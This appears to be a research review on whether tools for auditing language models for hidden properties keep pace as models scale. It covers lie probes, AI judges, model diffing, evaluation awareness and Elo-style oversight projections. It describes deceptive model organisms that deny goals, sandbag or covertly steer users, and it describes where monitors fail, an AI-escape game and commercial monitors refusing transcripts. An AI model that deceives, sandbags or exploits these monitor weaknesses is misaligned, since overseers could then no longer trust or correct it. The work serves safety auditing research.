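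The FIBS team also tested seven of the 27-billion-parameter model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, along with a new one. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 across the eight, compared with 0.75 for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes. The difference is approximate because the two studies did not use identical sets of answers, but it suggests that detection can improve considerably within months on unchanged targets.

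A simpler method without a probe did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. The researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The lie was still detectable from these organisms' output probabilities even though they denied it, so the more elaborate probe can't account for all of the better results.

A probe for lies can catch a model's false denials to one group of users and miss the same denials to another. One model organism steers business customers towards a fictitious cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with users of the free version. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, with 2 per cent false alarms. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the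 model plays a different character for free users, and that this character may not "believe" it has the goal.

The other organism underperforms on maths questions. The probe's AUROC on its denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. A probe for lies can only detect a contradiction with what the model believes at that moment, so clearer activations in a larger model would not help an audit that failed to bring out the relevant belief.

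### Stronger models as judges

An auditor without access to activations can use a stronger AI model to read the target's answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether this helps detect hidden intentions, their term for covert attempts to influence the user. Their ten categories include covert advertising, false claims of consensus and emotional manipulation. They used prompts to make two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, show these behaviours openly in half of the test cases. The judge models saw one question and one answer at a time.

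The researchers gave the judges prompts with three levels of help. The easiest version included a description of the category to look for, another included descriptions of all ten categories, and the hardest contained only the question of whether the answer was manipulative.

| Judge | Help given | Hidden intentions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right category | 12% | 10% |
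| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right category | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | The right category | 22% | 10% |
| o3 | All ten categories | 33% | 13% |
| o3 | None | 52% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 is much newer and more capable than GPT-4.1, but it missed more hidden intentions at every level of help. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, missed more than half when it wasn't given a category. Claude Opus 4, also without a category, missed only 2 per cent but raised false alarms on 66 per cent of the clean answers.

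The judges differ partly in where they set the threshold for an alarm. Without a category, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.81, because GPT-5.4's lower rate of false alarms offset its extra misses. That could make GPT-5.4 the better choice when manipulation is rare. If 1 in 100 answers were manipulative, about 1 in 15 of GPT-5.4's alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 25 of GPT-4.1's. The study therefore shows no overall improvement from the older judge to the newer one, but it doesn't show that stronger judges are worse.

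Telling the auditor which category to look for helped more consistently, reducing misses by 8 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 9 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for o3. These three models are well behind the strongest available at the end of 2026, and comparing them can't establish a trend for auditors in general. On a different task, GPT-5.5 Pro was very good at detecting lies when it could read the target's chain of thought.

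Stronger models may also refuse to do the auditing. In the sabotage tests, the FIBS team tried Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors. All three did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the commercial providers' safety filters blocked some requests. An auditor who upgrades to the latest commercial model can't assume it will examine transcripts of dangerous behaviour.

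### What a small base model can detect

How an auditor uses a model can matter more than how capable the model is. A *base model* has only been pretrained, so it continues text but has not learned to act as an assistant. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a base model with 7 billion parameters to detect secret instructions given to another model.

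Amram told an assistant model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should therefore act helpfully. It then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Filters removed any answer that looked unusual. To test an answer x to a question q, the base model calculates how probable x would be after each of two descriptions of the assistant. Description A mentions the secret wish to harm, and description B is neutral. The score is the difference in log probability:

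score(x) = ln P(x | description A, q) − ln P(x | description B, q)

A positive score means the answer fits the harmful description better. A single answer is often weak evidence, so Amram added the scores of 30 answers. The totals separated the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when Amram showed it the same answers and asked which assistant had written them. The model that had written the answers scored 0.36.

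The method also works when the auditor has no base model from the target's family. A Qwen base model scored 0.82 on the Olmo answers, while Qwen's assistant version scored 0.61, although Amram gave it the exact secret instructions. Amram suggests that base models from different companies resemble one another because they learn from similar text, and that later training makes them diverge.

Both model families had 7 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether a larger base model would detect more. The secret wishes came from prompts, and the auditor had to supply the right description. When Amram used a vague description that mentioned only "a hidden intention", the method also flagged a model told only to love owls, because the description mostly detected the presence of a system prompt.

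### Spending more computation

*Monitoring monitorability* measured the effect of computation by both the target and the monitor. Longer chains of thought from the target were typically easier to monitor, which is consistent with the advantage of smaller models that reason for longer. Such models need more computation for each answer, which whoever runs the target has to provide.

*Monitoring monitorability* found that a weak monitor detected more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when the monitor had more computation for reasoning. Access to the agent's chain of thought improved detection and made the additional computation more useful. Asking the agent follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies improved detection further.

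Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the monitor's computation adds 1 percentage point to the detection rate when it sees only actions, and 3 points when it also sees the reasoning. Raising the rate by 6 points then takes 4 times as much computation with the reasoning and 64 times as much without it. If chains of thought become less informative, an auditor could therefore start from a lower detection rate and also need more computation for each improvement.

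According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

An auditor can also spend computation on collecting more answers. In one of Amram's experiments, the base model had to tell number sequences written by an owl-loving assistant from those written by a train-loving one. Its AUROC was 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with 30. This is close to what independent pieces of weak evidence would produce. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then for k answers:

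AUROC(k) = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUROC(1)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance between the two groups' scores into a probability. Starting from 0.62, the formula predicts 0.95 for 30 answers.

Because of the square root, the auditor needs many more answers when the signal is weak. If a larger target halved the distance between the groups, the AUROC from one answer would fall from 0.62 to 0.56, and the auditor would need 120 answers instead of 30 to get the same result. A signal ten times weaker would require 100 times as many answers, whereas a tenfold fall in the rate of clear slips requires only ten times as many questions.

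Additional answers also help less when the auditor has more possibilities to consider. Amram asked the base model to pick the right prompt from six, where guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. It was right 50 per cent of the time with 10 answers and 56 per cent with 30. Some of its errors evidently come from descriptions that don't fit the answers well, and more answers don't correct those errors.

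### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has no hypothesis can look for what changed between two versions of a model, an approach called *model diffing*. If the earlier version is trustworthy, a hidden property that arose in later training must be among those changes. Different diffing methods require different kinds of access to the models.

Some methods compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The method finds the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it points in those directions. The auditor needs both sets of weights, but not the trigger or the training data.

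*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the weights in another way. It subtracts the old weight matrix from the new one and breaks the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

W(new) − W(old) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component consists of a strength σ and two direction vectors, u and v. The method keeps only the largest component, on the assumption that it contains most of the implanted behaviour. On AuditBench, the method substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on transcripts, which were already the harder group.

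The paper's other method needs only output probabilities. It favours tokens to which the target assigns a higher probability than a reference model does, which can make the target produce words it would normally almost never write. If no earlier version is available, the reference can be a model with a safety prompt. *Diff Mining* (2026) also uses differences in output probabilities between a fine-tuned model and its base.

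Comparing the text that models produce requires the least access. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs. An improved version of this method performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it usually described the differences at a more abstract level. So for this task, access to a model's internals has not given the auditor a clear advantage.

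Methods that compare a model with an earlier version may be harder to use on the largest models than on model organisms. Researchers usually make an organism by adding one behaviour to a public model, so the two versions differ in little else. *Diff Mining* cites other researchers' argument that such narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to detect. A company's post-training adds thousands of intended behaviours, so a hidden property might account for only a small part of the change. If the earlier version already had the hidden property, the comparison wouldn't show it.

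A new generation may also have a different architecture, in which case the auditor can't subtract one set of weights from the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this with a *crosscoder*, a tool that learns a shared set of features from the activations of two models and identifies those found in only one. The paper presents this as a first step that requires rigorous validation by other methods.

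### What carries over to a new target

Moving to a new target usually means rebuilding part of the tool.

| Tool | Access needed | What the auditor must redo | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Target's activations | Train the probe and set its threshold | Training transcripts and most settings |
| AI judge | Target's text, ideally with its reasoning | Check the false alarm rate | The judge and its prompt |
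| Base-model scoring | Target's text, plus any suitable base model | Calibrate the scores for each pair of descriptions | The base model and the descriptions |
| Comparison of weights | Weights of the target and an earlier version | Calculate the difference | The method |
| Comparison of output probabilities | Probabilities from the target and a reference model | Choose a reference and compare again | The method |
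| Crosscoder | Activations of both models | Train it on the new pair | The training method |

A probe's weights do not carry over from one model to another because each model arranges its activations differently. Qwen3.5 9B and 397B both represent each token with 4,096 numbers per layer, so a probe for one would fit the other, but nothing ensures that the same position means the same thing in both models. FIBS therefore trained new probes for every target.

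The settings for training a probe transferred better. The researchers chose them on Qwen3.5 397B, then repeated the search for all four probe designs on Kimi K3 and the largest Nemotron model. The original settings were the best or second best in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the MLPEnsemble on Kimi K3, where better settings would have raised AUROC on held-out training transcripts from 0.917 to 0.946. Poor settings may therefore explain part of that probe's weaker result on Kimi K3.

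Setting thresholds is a bigger problem in practice. FIBS reports how much sabotage each probe caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate, using a threshold set on harmless steps from the same test. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B caught at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. To set a comparable threshold for a new model, an auditor would need examples of the model's behaviour that they were sure were harmless.

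The FIBS results trend upward, but the researchers used new activations, a new probe and a new threshold for each target. The trend therefore supports a projection only for auditors who can repeat those steps on the larger model. A company can do this for its own models, but an outside auditor who can only exchange text with the target cannot.

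## Modelling detection as a contest between two growing abilities

The target's concealment and the auditor's tools both change with scale, so projecting a detection rate requires a rule that combines them. The simplest one comes from chess, where the Elo system gives each player a rating and uses the difference between two ratings to predict who will win. Let A be the auditor's rating for finding hidden properties and C the target's rating for concealing them. Then:

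P(detection) = 1 / [1 + 10^((C − A)/400)]

When the auditor and the target have equal ratings, the detection rate is 50 per cent. The scale follows the chess convention that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the detection rate is 91 per cent if the auditor leads by 400 points and 9 per cent if the target does.

### From two ratings to a projection

In this model, the *log-odds* of detection, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal the auditor's lead, A − C, multiplied by 0.00576 (ln 10 divided by 400). Suppose the auditor's rating rises by *a* points and the target's by *c* points each time the target's parameter count grows tenfold. Plotted against the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, the log-odds then form a straight line with a slope of 0.00576 × (a − c). Because the slope depends only on the difference between the growth rates, gains of 160 points for the auditor and 260 for the target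 produce the same detection rates as gains of 0 and 100, given the same starting lead.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law in compute. The paper cites studies that fitted ratings to training compute in the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. Those studies make a linear relationship a reasonable starting point, but they don't show that auditing or concealment grows in the same way.

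In a hypothetical example, an auditor finds 80 per cent of hidden properties in targets with 8 billion parameters and 70 per cent in targets with 70 billion.

| Target size | Detection rate | Log-odds | Auditor's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 70 billion | 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| 1,000 billion (projected) | 55% | 0.19 | 32 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is 0.94 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, and the log-odds fall by 0.54, so the slope is −0.57 per tenfold increase. Going to 1,000 billion adds another 1.15 tenfold increases. The projected log-odds are therefore 0.85 − 0.57 × 1.15 = 0.19, a detection rate of about 55 per cent.

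If the slope instead steepens to −1.5 beyond 70 billion parameters, the log-odds at 1,000 billion are −0.88 and the rate is about 29 per cent. Both lines pass through the two measured points, so the data don't favour either one. More audits at 8 and 70 billion would make those two rates more precise but would not show whether the slope changes beyond 70 billion.

### What plateaus do to a projection

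Such a bend could occur because one side stops improving. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose that a model's rating at a particular task rises with its general capability g only between two thresholds, g₁ and g₂:

- rating = E₁, if g is below g₁
- rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- rating = E₂, if g is above g₂

Below g₁ the model is too weak to do the task, and above g₂ extra capability no longer helps. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings in the game were flat for the weakest models, rose with general capability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

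Suppose that in the invented example the target gains 260 points per tenfold increase in size and the auditor gains 160. The table shows how the projection changes if either one reaches its upper plateau at 70 billion parameters.

| Beyond 70 billion parameters | Detection rate at 1,000 billion |
|---|---|
| Both ratings keep rising | 55% |
| The auditor's rating stops rising | 29% |
| The target's rating stops rising | 87% |
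| Both ratings stop rising | 70% |

A plateau in the auditor's rating produces the steeper slope of −1.5, even though the target's concealment improves no faster than before.

A lower plateau can make the projection too optimistic. Suppose the targets at 8 and 70 billion parameters are both too weak to conceal anything well, so only the auditor improves between them. Detection might rise from 70 to 85 per cent, giving a projection of 94 per cent at 1,000 billion. But if the targets' concealment ability grows by 260 points per tenfold increase in parameters from 70 billion onwards, the true rate at 1,000 billion will be 74 per cent, which is lower than at 70 billion.

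The auditor's plateau can also come from a lack of evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) examines monitors that look for one customer's private data leaking into another customer's results. It shows that a monitor that sees a single exchange can't have a balanced accuracy above

½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that leaking and non-leaking systems give to any set of outputs. If the two systems produce outputs with identical probabilities, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 0.5, however capable it is. If TV is 0.4, the best possible score is 0.7. The same limit would apply to an auditor who reads stories that a concealing model would have written anyway, and upgrading the auditor's AI model would not lift it.

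The rating formula also needs adjusting when a detector can succeed by guessing. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but the formula allows scores down to zero. One solution is to apply the formula only to the range between 0.5 and 1. If the 80 and 70 per cent in the example were balanced accuracies, this adjustment would raise the projection for 1,000 billion parameters from 55 to 60 per cent.

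### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used four games to rate 14 language models separately as overseers and as adversaries. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the adversary inserts a hidden flaw into a program and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, the adversary plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

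| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Adversary's rating as capability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The overseer gained more from general capability in three of the four games, so an overseer upgraded along with the adversary would tend to do better over time. But these slopes are uncertain. In Debate, both ratings were mostly flat on one of the four question sets. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' online summary, reports that the adversary's rating in Wargames also rose, but more slowly than the overseer's.

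In the Backdoor Code game, an adversary's rating can rise without any improvement in concealment. To win, the adversary had to write a flaw that passed the program's normal tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input, and escaped the overseer's notice. More capable models won more often because more of their flaws worked. Among flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice.

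The success rates in the table assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the final target. Every check must succeed, so the overall rate is the product of the rates at each step. The researchers chose the number of steps that maximized this product.

As an invented example, suppose both ratings rise one point for each point of general capability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary. If the final adversary is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, a single check succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two checks across gaps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three checks, the chance that all succeed falls to 56 per cent. Without the overseer's initial advantage, a single check succeeds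 9 per cent of the time and two checks both succeed 6 per cent of the time, so adding checks lowers the overall chance of success.

A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games, so Debate's much higher figure of 51.7 per cent does not show much better performance. All four figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points, so the researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed no plateau.

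### A measured curve for the capability gap

The best direct test of whether success depends on the capability gap comes from *red-teaming*, in which an attacker tries to make a model break its safety rules. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and defined the gap as the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the attacker's success. The median line was:

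log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This has the same form as the rating model, except that the researchers estimated the steepness from data and added a constant that favours the target. The table applies the line to an attacker that scores 62 per cent on the exam, about the same as the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | +0.98 | 71% |
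| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 82% | −1.03 | 7% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched success rates on the most capable closed models in the study, all of which outscored every attacker. Because the curve was not fitted to these models, the match supports projection better than a good fit to the original data would.

Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, resisted attackers far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The researchers left them out of the median. Similarly, if a developer's training happened to reward a model for concealing a property, that model could be much harder to audit than its general capability would suggest.

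The curve may also be a poor guide to how steep the fall would be in an audit. A red-teamer knows what result to aim for and can see when an attempt has worked, so the researchers could count the best of up to 25 attempts. An auditor looking for an unknown property may not recognise success.

### Fixed and co-scaled auditors

With a fixed auditor, the rating A stays constant and the target's whole gain lowers the detection rate. With a co-scaled auditor, only the difference between the two gains affects the rate. In the invented example, the projected rate at 1,000 billion parameters is 55 per cent if the auditor's upgrades continue and 29 per cent if they stop at 70 billion. The rate is also 29 per cent if the auditor reaches its plateau. Once upgrades no longer improve the auditor's rating, spending more on them can't restore the higher rate.

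A person working without AI tools is the clearest case of a fixed auditor. Panfilov and colleagues forecast how well a human red-teamer would do against future models, assuming the person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. On their median line, this person would succeed 31 per cent of the time against an equally capable target and 11 per cent of the time against one that scores 95 per cent.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied the strength of both monitors and targets in a task closer to auditing. The researchers trained eight models to exploit loopholes in maths tasks, then had Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the models' chains of thought. Larger monitors detected more cheating in every setting, and stronger cheating models were harder to catch. The 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion one. If monitors kept levelling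 off while targets kept improving, even a monitor scaled up along with its target would fall behind.

A fixed auditor can also do better as its targets become more capable. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a fixed judge did better on more capable models that had been prompted to lie. In the rating model, this means C fell as those targets became more capable. A value of *c* estimated from one kind of concealment may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

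One part of *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) provides a series in which the auditor always matches the target, because copies of the same model play both the impostors and the crewmates in the game Among Us. The impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the crewmates discuss the evidence and vote to eject suspects.

| Model family | Crewmates' win rate, from smallest to largest model |
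|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) | 40%, 67%, 83% |
| Qwen3 (4, 8 and 32 billion) | 77%, 63%, 78% |

Detection clearly improved with size in the Llama series, although its three models come from different releases. The Qwen series showed no steady trend. Each rate comes from 120 games, so the margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

Matched pairs show only the difference between *a* and *c*. To estimate them separately, researchers need to test several auditors on several targets. With three auditors and three sizes of model organism, for example, they would have nine detection rates. Comparing one auditor's rates across targets would show how concealment grows, and comparing auditors on one target would show how much an upgrade helps. Researchers could also use these rates to make projections for both fixed and co-scaled auditors.

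Probes don't fit neatly into either category. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained each probe on the target's activations, so part of the rise in A came from the target rather than from an upgrade by the auditor.

### Whether one rating per side is enough

Under the rating model, one auditor's lead over another is the same on every target. The AuditBench results contradict this. Scaffolded text completion led ordinary chat by 393 rating points on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but no tool led by more than about 20 points on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training. No single rating for scaffolded text completion could predict both results.

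*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo ratings can mispredict results even when the players have a consistent order. Suppose player X wins 55 per cent of its games against Y and 55 per cent against Z, while Y wins 95 per cent of its games against Z. X is the best player because it usually beats both of the others. But Y's average win rate over its two opponents is 70 per cent and X's is 55, so the Elo system rates Y higher and wrongly predicts that Y will usually beat X.

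Strength labels can also mislead in chess. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested a chess program at several strength settings. The setting labelled 2500 scored 93.8 per cent against the one labelled 2000, which won all 200 of its games against the weakest setting. But the 2500 setting scored only 93.9 per cent against that weakest setting. The labels put the strongest and weakest settings 1,150 points apart, but their games implied a gap of about 474. Anyone predicting that result from the labels would have been far too confident in the stronger side.

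Some games require a model with more than two numbers. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a small version of Mafia in which a killer lies, a detective who knows the truth accuses the killer, and a villager decides whom to believe. They modelled the killer's chance of winning, p, as:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = v × (m − d)

Here m is the killer's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. The Elo formula has no equivalent of v, because it assumes that every player is equally sensitive to differences in skill. The researchers fitted the model to 14,000 games between ten language models. On combinations excluded from the fitting, its squared error was 76.6 per cent lower than that of always predicting 50 per cent. It was least accurate when the killer's predicted chance of winning was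 high. A projection to much stronger targets would rely on the corresponding part of the curve, where the deceiver is much more skilled than the detective.

### Whether general capability predicts concealment

A projection based on parameters or exam scores also assumes that general capability predicts A and C well. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, it predicted A poorly. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more capable in general but scored 50.6 per cent, close to guessing and below two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

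Two studies of the game Among Us reached opposite conclusions about whether deception or detection improves more. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, rated 18 models separately as impostors and as crewmates over 2,054 games. Leading reasoning models were much better impostors than the others but no better at detecting impostors. Mirakhor found that larger models were somewhat better at detection but no better at deception.

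The disagreement may come partly from how the studies measured deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso based their ratings on wins, whereas Mirakhor also asked the crewmates whom they suspected before and after each discussion. In games between copies of the same model, impostors from all 21 models tested drew more suspicion to themselves, on average, by taking part in the discussions. They won by killing efficiently and surviving. When different models played each other, ratings based on wins correlated at 0.81 with skill at detection but only 0.22 with skill at deception, and two other rating systems did no better on deception. A rising impostor rating might therefore reflect better planning rather than better concealment, much as the adversary's rating in Backdoor Code reflected better programming.

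Ratings also may not transfer from one task to another. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 games, then recalculated the ratings for each type of game. Ratings from six games with hidden roles alone reproduced the overall ranking. But in games where players choose from a fixed set of moves and payoffs, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points behind.

Audits differ from all of these games in ways that could change both slopes. The players in Mafia know that someone is lying and what the lie is about, and the rules give the liar a reason to try hard. An auditor may be examining a model that has nothing to hide, or one that makes little effort to hide it. Backdoor Code also has no penalty for false alarms, because the overseer judges only programs that contain a flaw. A high rating in that game therefore doesn't show that an overseer could recognize when a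 model is hiding nothing.

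## Fitting a trend and testing the projection

To project a detection rate, researchers must choose the horizontal axis, the metric, the curve to fit and the models to include. They can then test the projection on a model they left out of the fit. These choices can change the conclusion. Two studies of evaluation awareness used the same test data and the same kind of probe, but one concluded that evaluation awareness rises predictably with model size and the other that it doesn't.

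### Two studies of evaluation awareness

Both studies start from 203 questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Each question has one answer that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. At every layer, the studies average the model's activations for each kind of answer and use the difference between the two averages as a probe. They then apply each probe to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use, and calculate its AUROC. The model's score is the highest AUROC from any layer.

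In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models from four families, including Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They plotted the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 against model size and reported a power law, a curve on which doubling the size multiplies that distance by the same factor each time. They proposed using the curve to forecast results for larger models, but gave no exponent and did not test it on a model left out of the fit. They excluded Qwen models because of anomalous results, which they linked to reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training.

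In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, with more sizes per family, and also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from a test. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the model and 1 is its last layer.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
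| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

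The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma scores fall steadily. In both families the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to much earlier in the largest. Llama has only two sizes, too close together to show a trend.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their main analyses have no models in common, since Manek used different generations of Gemma and Llama. Both studies also tested Qwen 2.5, and both found no steady rise and the same best layer, the second, in the 32-billion-parameter model. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether researchers may exclude Qwen as an exception. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, although the models may have seen other writing about AI tests. Excluding a family after its results did not fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

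Chaudhary and colleagues' upward trend survived one later check. Picking the best of many layers inflates a score, and larger models often have more layers to pick from. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, corrected for this, and the correlation between score and size across the 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. However, a correlation of 0.60 means size accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in scores, which is a weak basis for predicting the score of any single larger model.

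### What the probe score measures

Noël also found that the trend depends on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. The experiment placed identical tasks after six prompts that announced a test and six that described ordinary use, which gave 36 possible pairs. The table shows how far the AUROC was from 0.5 on four Qwen 2.5 models for three of these pairs, all with the same test prompt.

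| Ordinary-use prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A routine request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. With only four models, this split could have been noise. But when Noël divided the test items into halves and calculated each pair's slope on both, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so each pair has a fairly stable trend. On two other model families, 67 and 83 per cent of pairs gave a positive correlation. A researcher who used one pair could therefore have reported either direction in good faith, depending on the pair.

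Another weakness is that the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, while the real ones are requests such as writing a message. A classifier that only counted words could therefore separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately on Llama 3.1 8B and warned that a probe sensitive to format can give false confidence. This problem may be fixable, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that earlier work recovered a genuine signal of context by training probes on pairs in which format and context did not match.

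Even a valid probe measures only what a simple classifier can read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC in Manek's study but did no better than chance when asked directly, and 40 per cent of its answers were unusable. The falling scores in Gemma could mean that larger models recognise tests less well, or that they store the same information in a form this probe can't read. The shift in the best layer is also uncertain. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically varied over about a quarter of the model's depth, and in one case over 83 per cent.

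Testing more items with a single prompt or tool makes its score more precise but doesn't show whether another prompt or tool would reverse the trend. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine prompt pairs if the models differ as much as published scores imply, and more if they differ less.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Both studies put parameter count on the horizontal axis. It is easy to look up for open-weight models, but it leaves out how much training a model has had. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for tasks such as telling true statements from false ones, and measured *probe error* (1 − AUROC). They tested OLMo-3 7B at several points during pretraining, and the error fell from 0.286 early on to 0.105 near the end while the parameter count stayed the same.

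Parameter count is also ambiguous for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen 3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The curve for ordinary Qwen 3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. Wu and Wei measured 0.044, so neither count gives an accurate prediction.

A general capability score avoids some of these problems. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared four ways to predict a model's score on one benchmark. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points using a combined score from other benchmarks, 8.0 using a Chatbot Arena rating, 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date.

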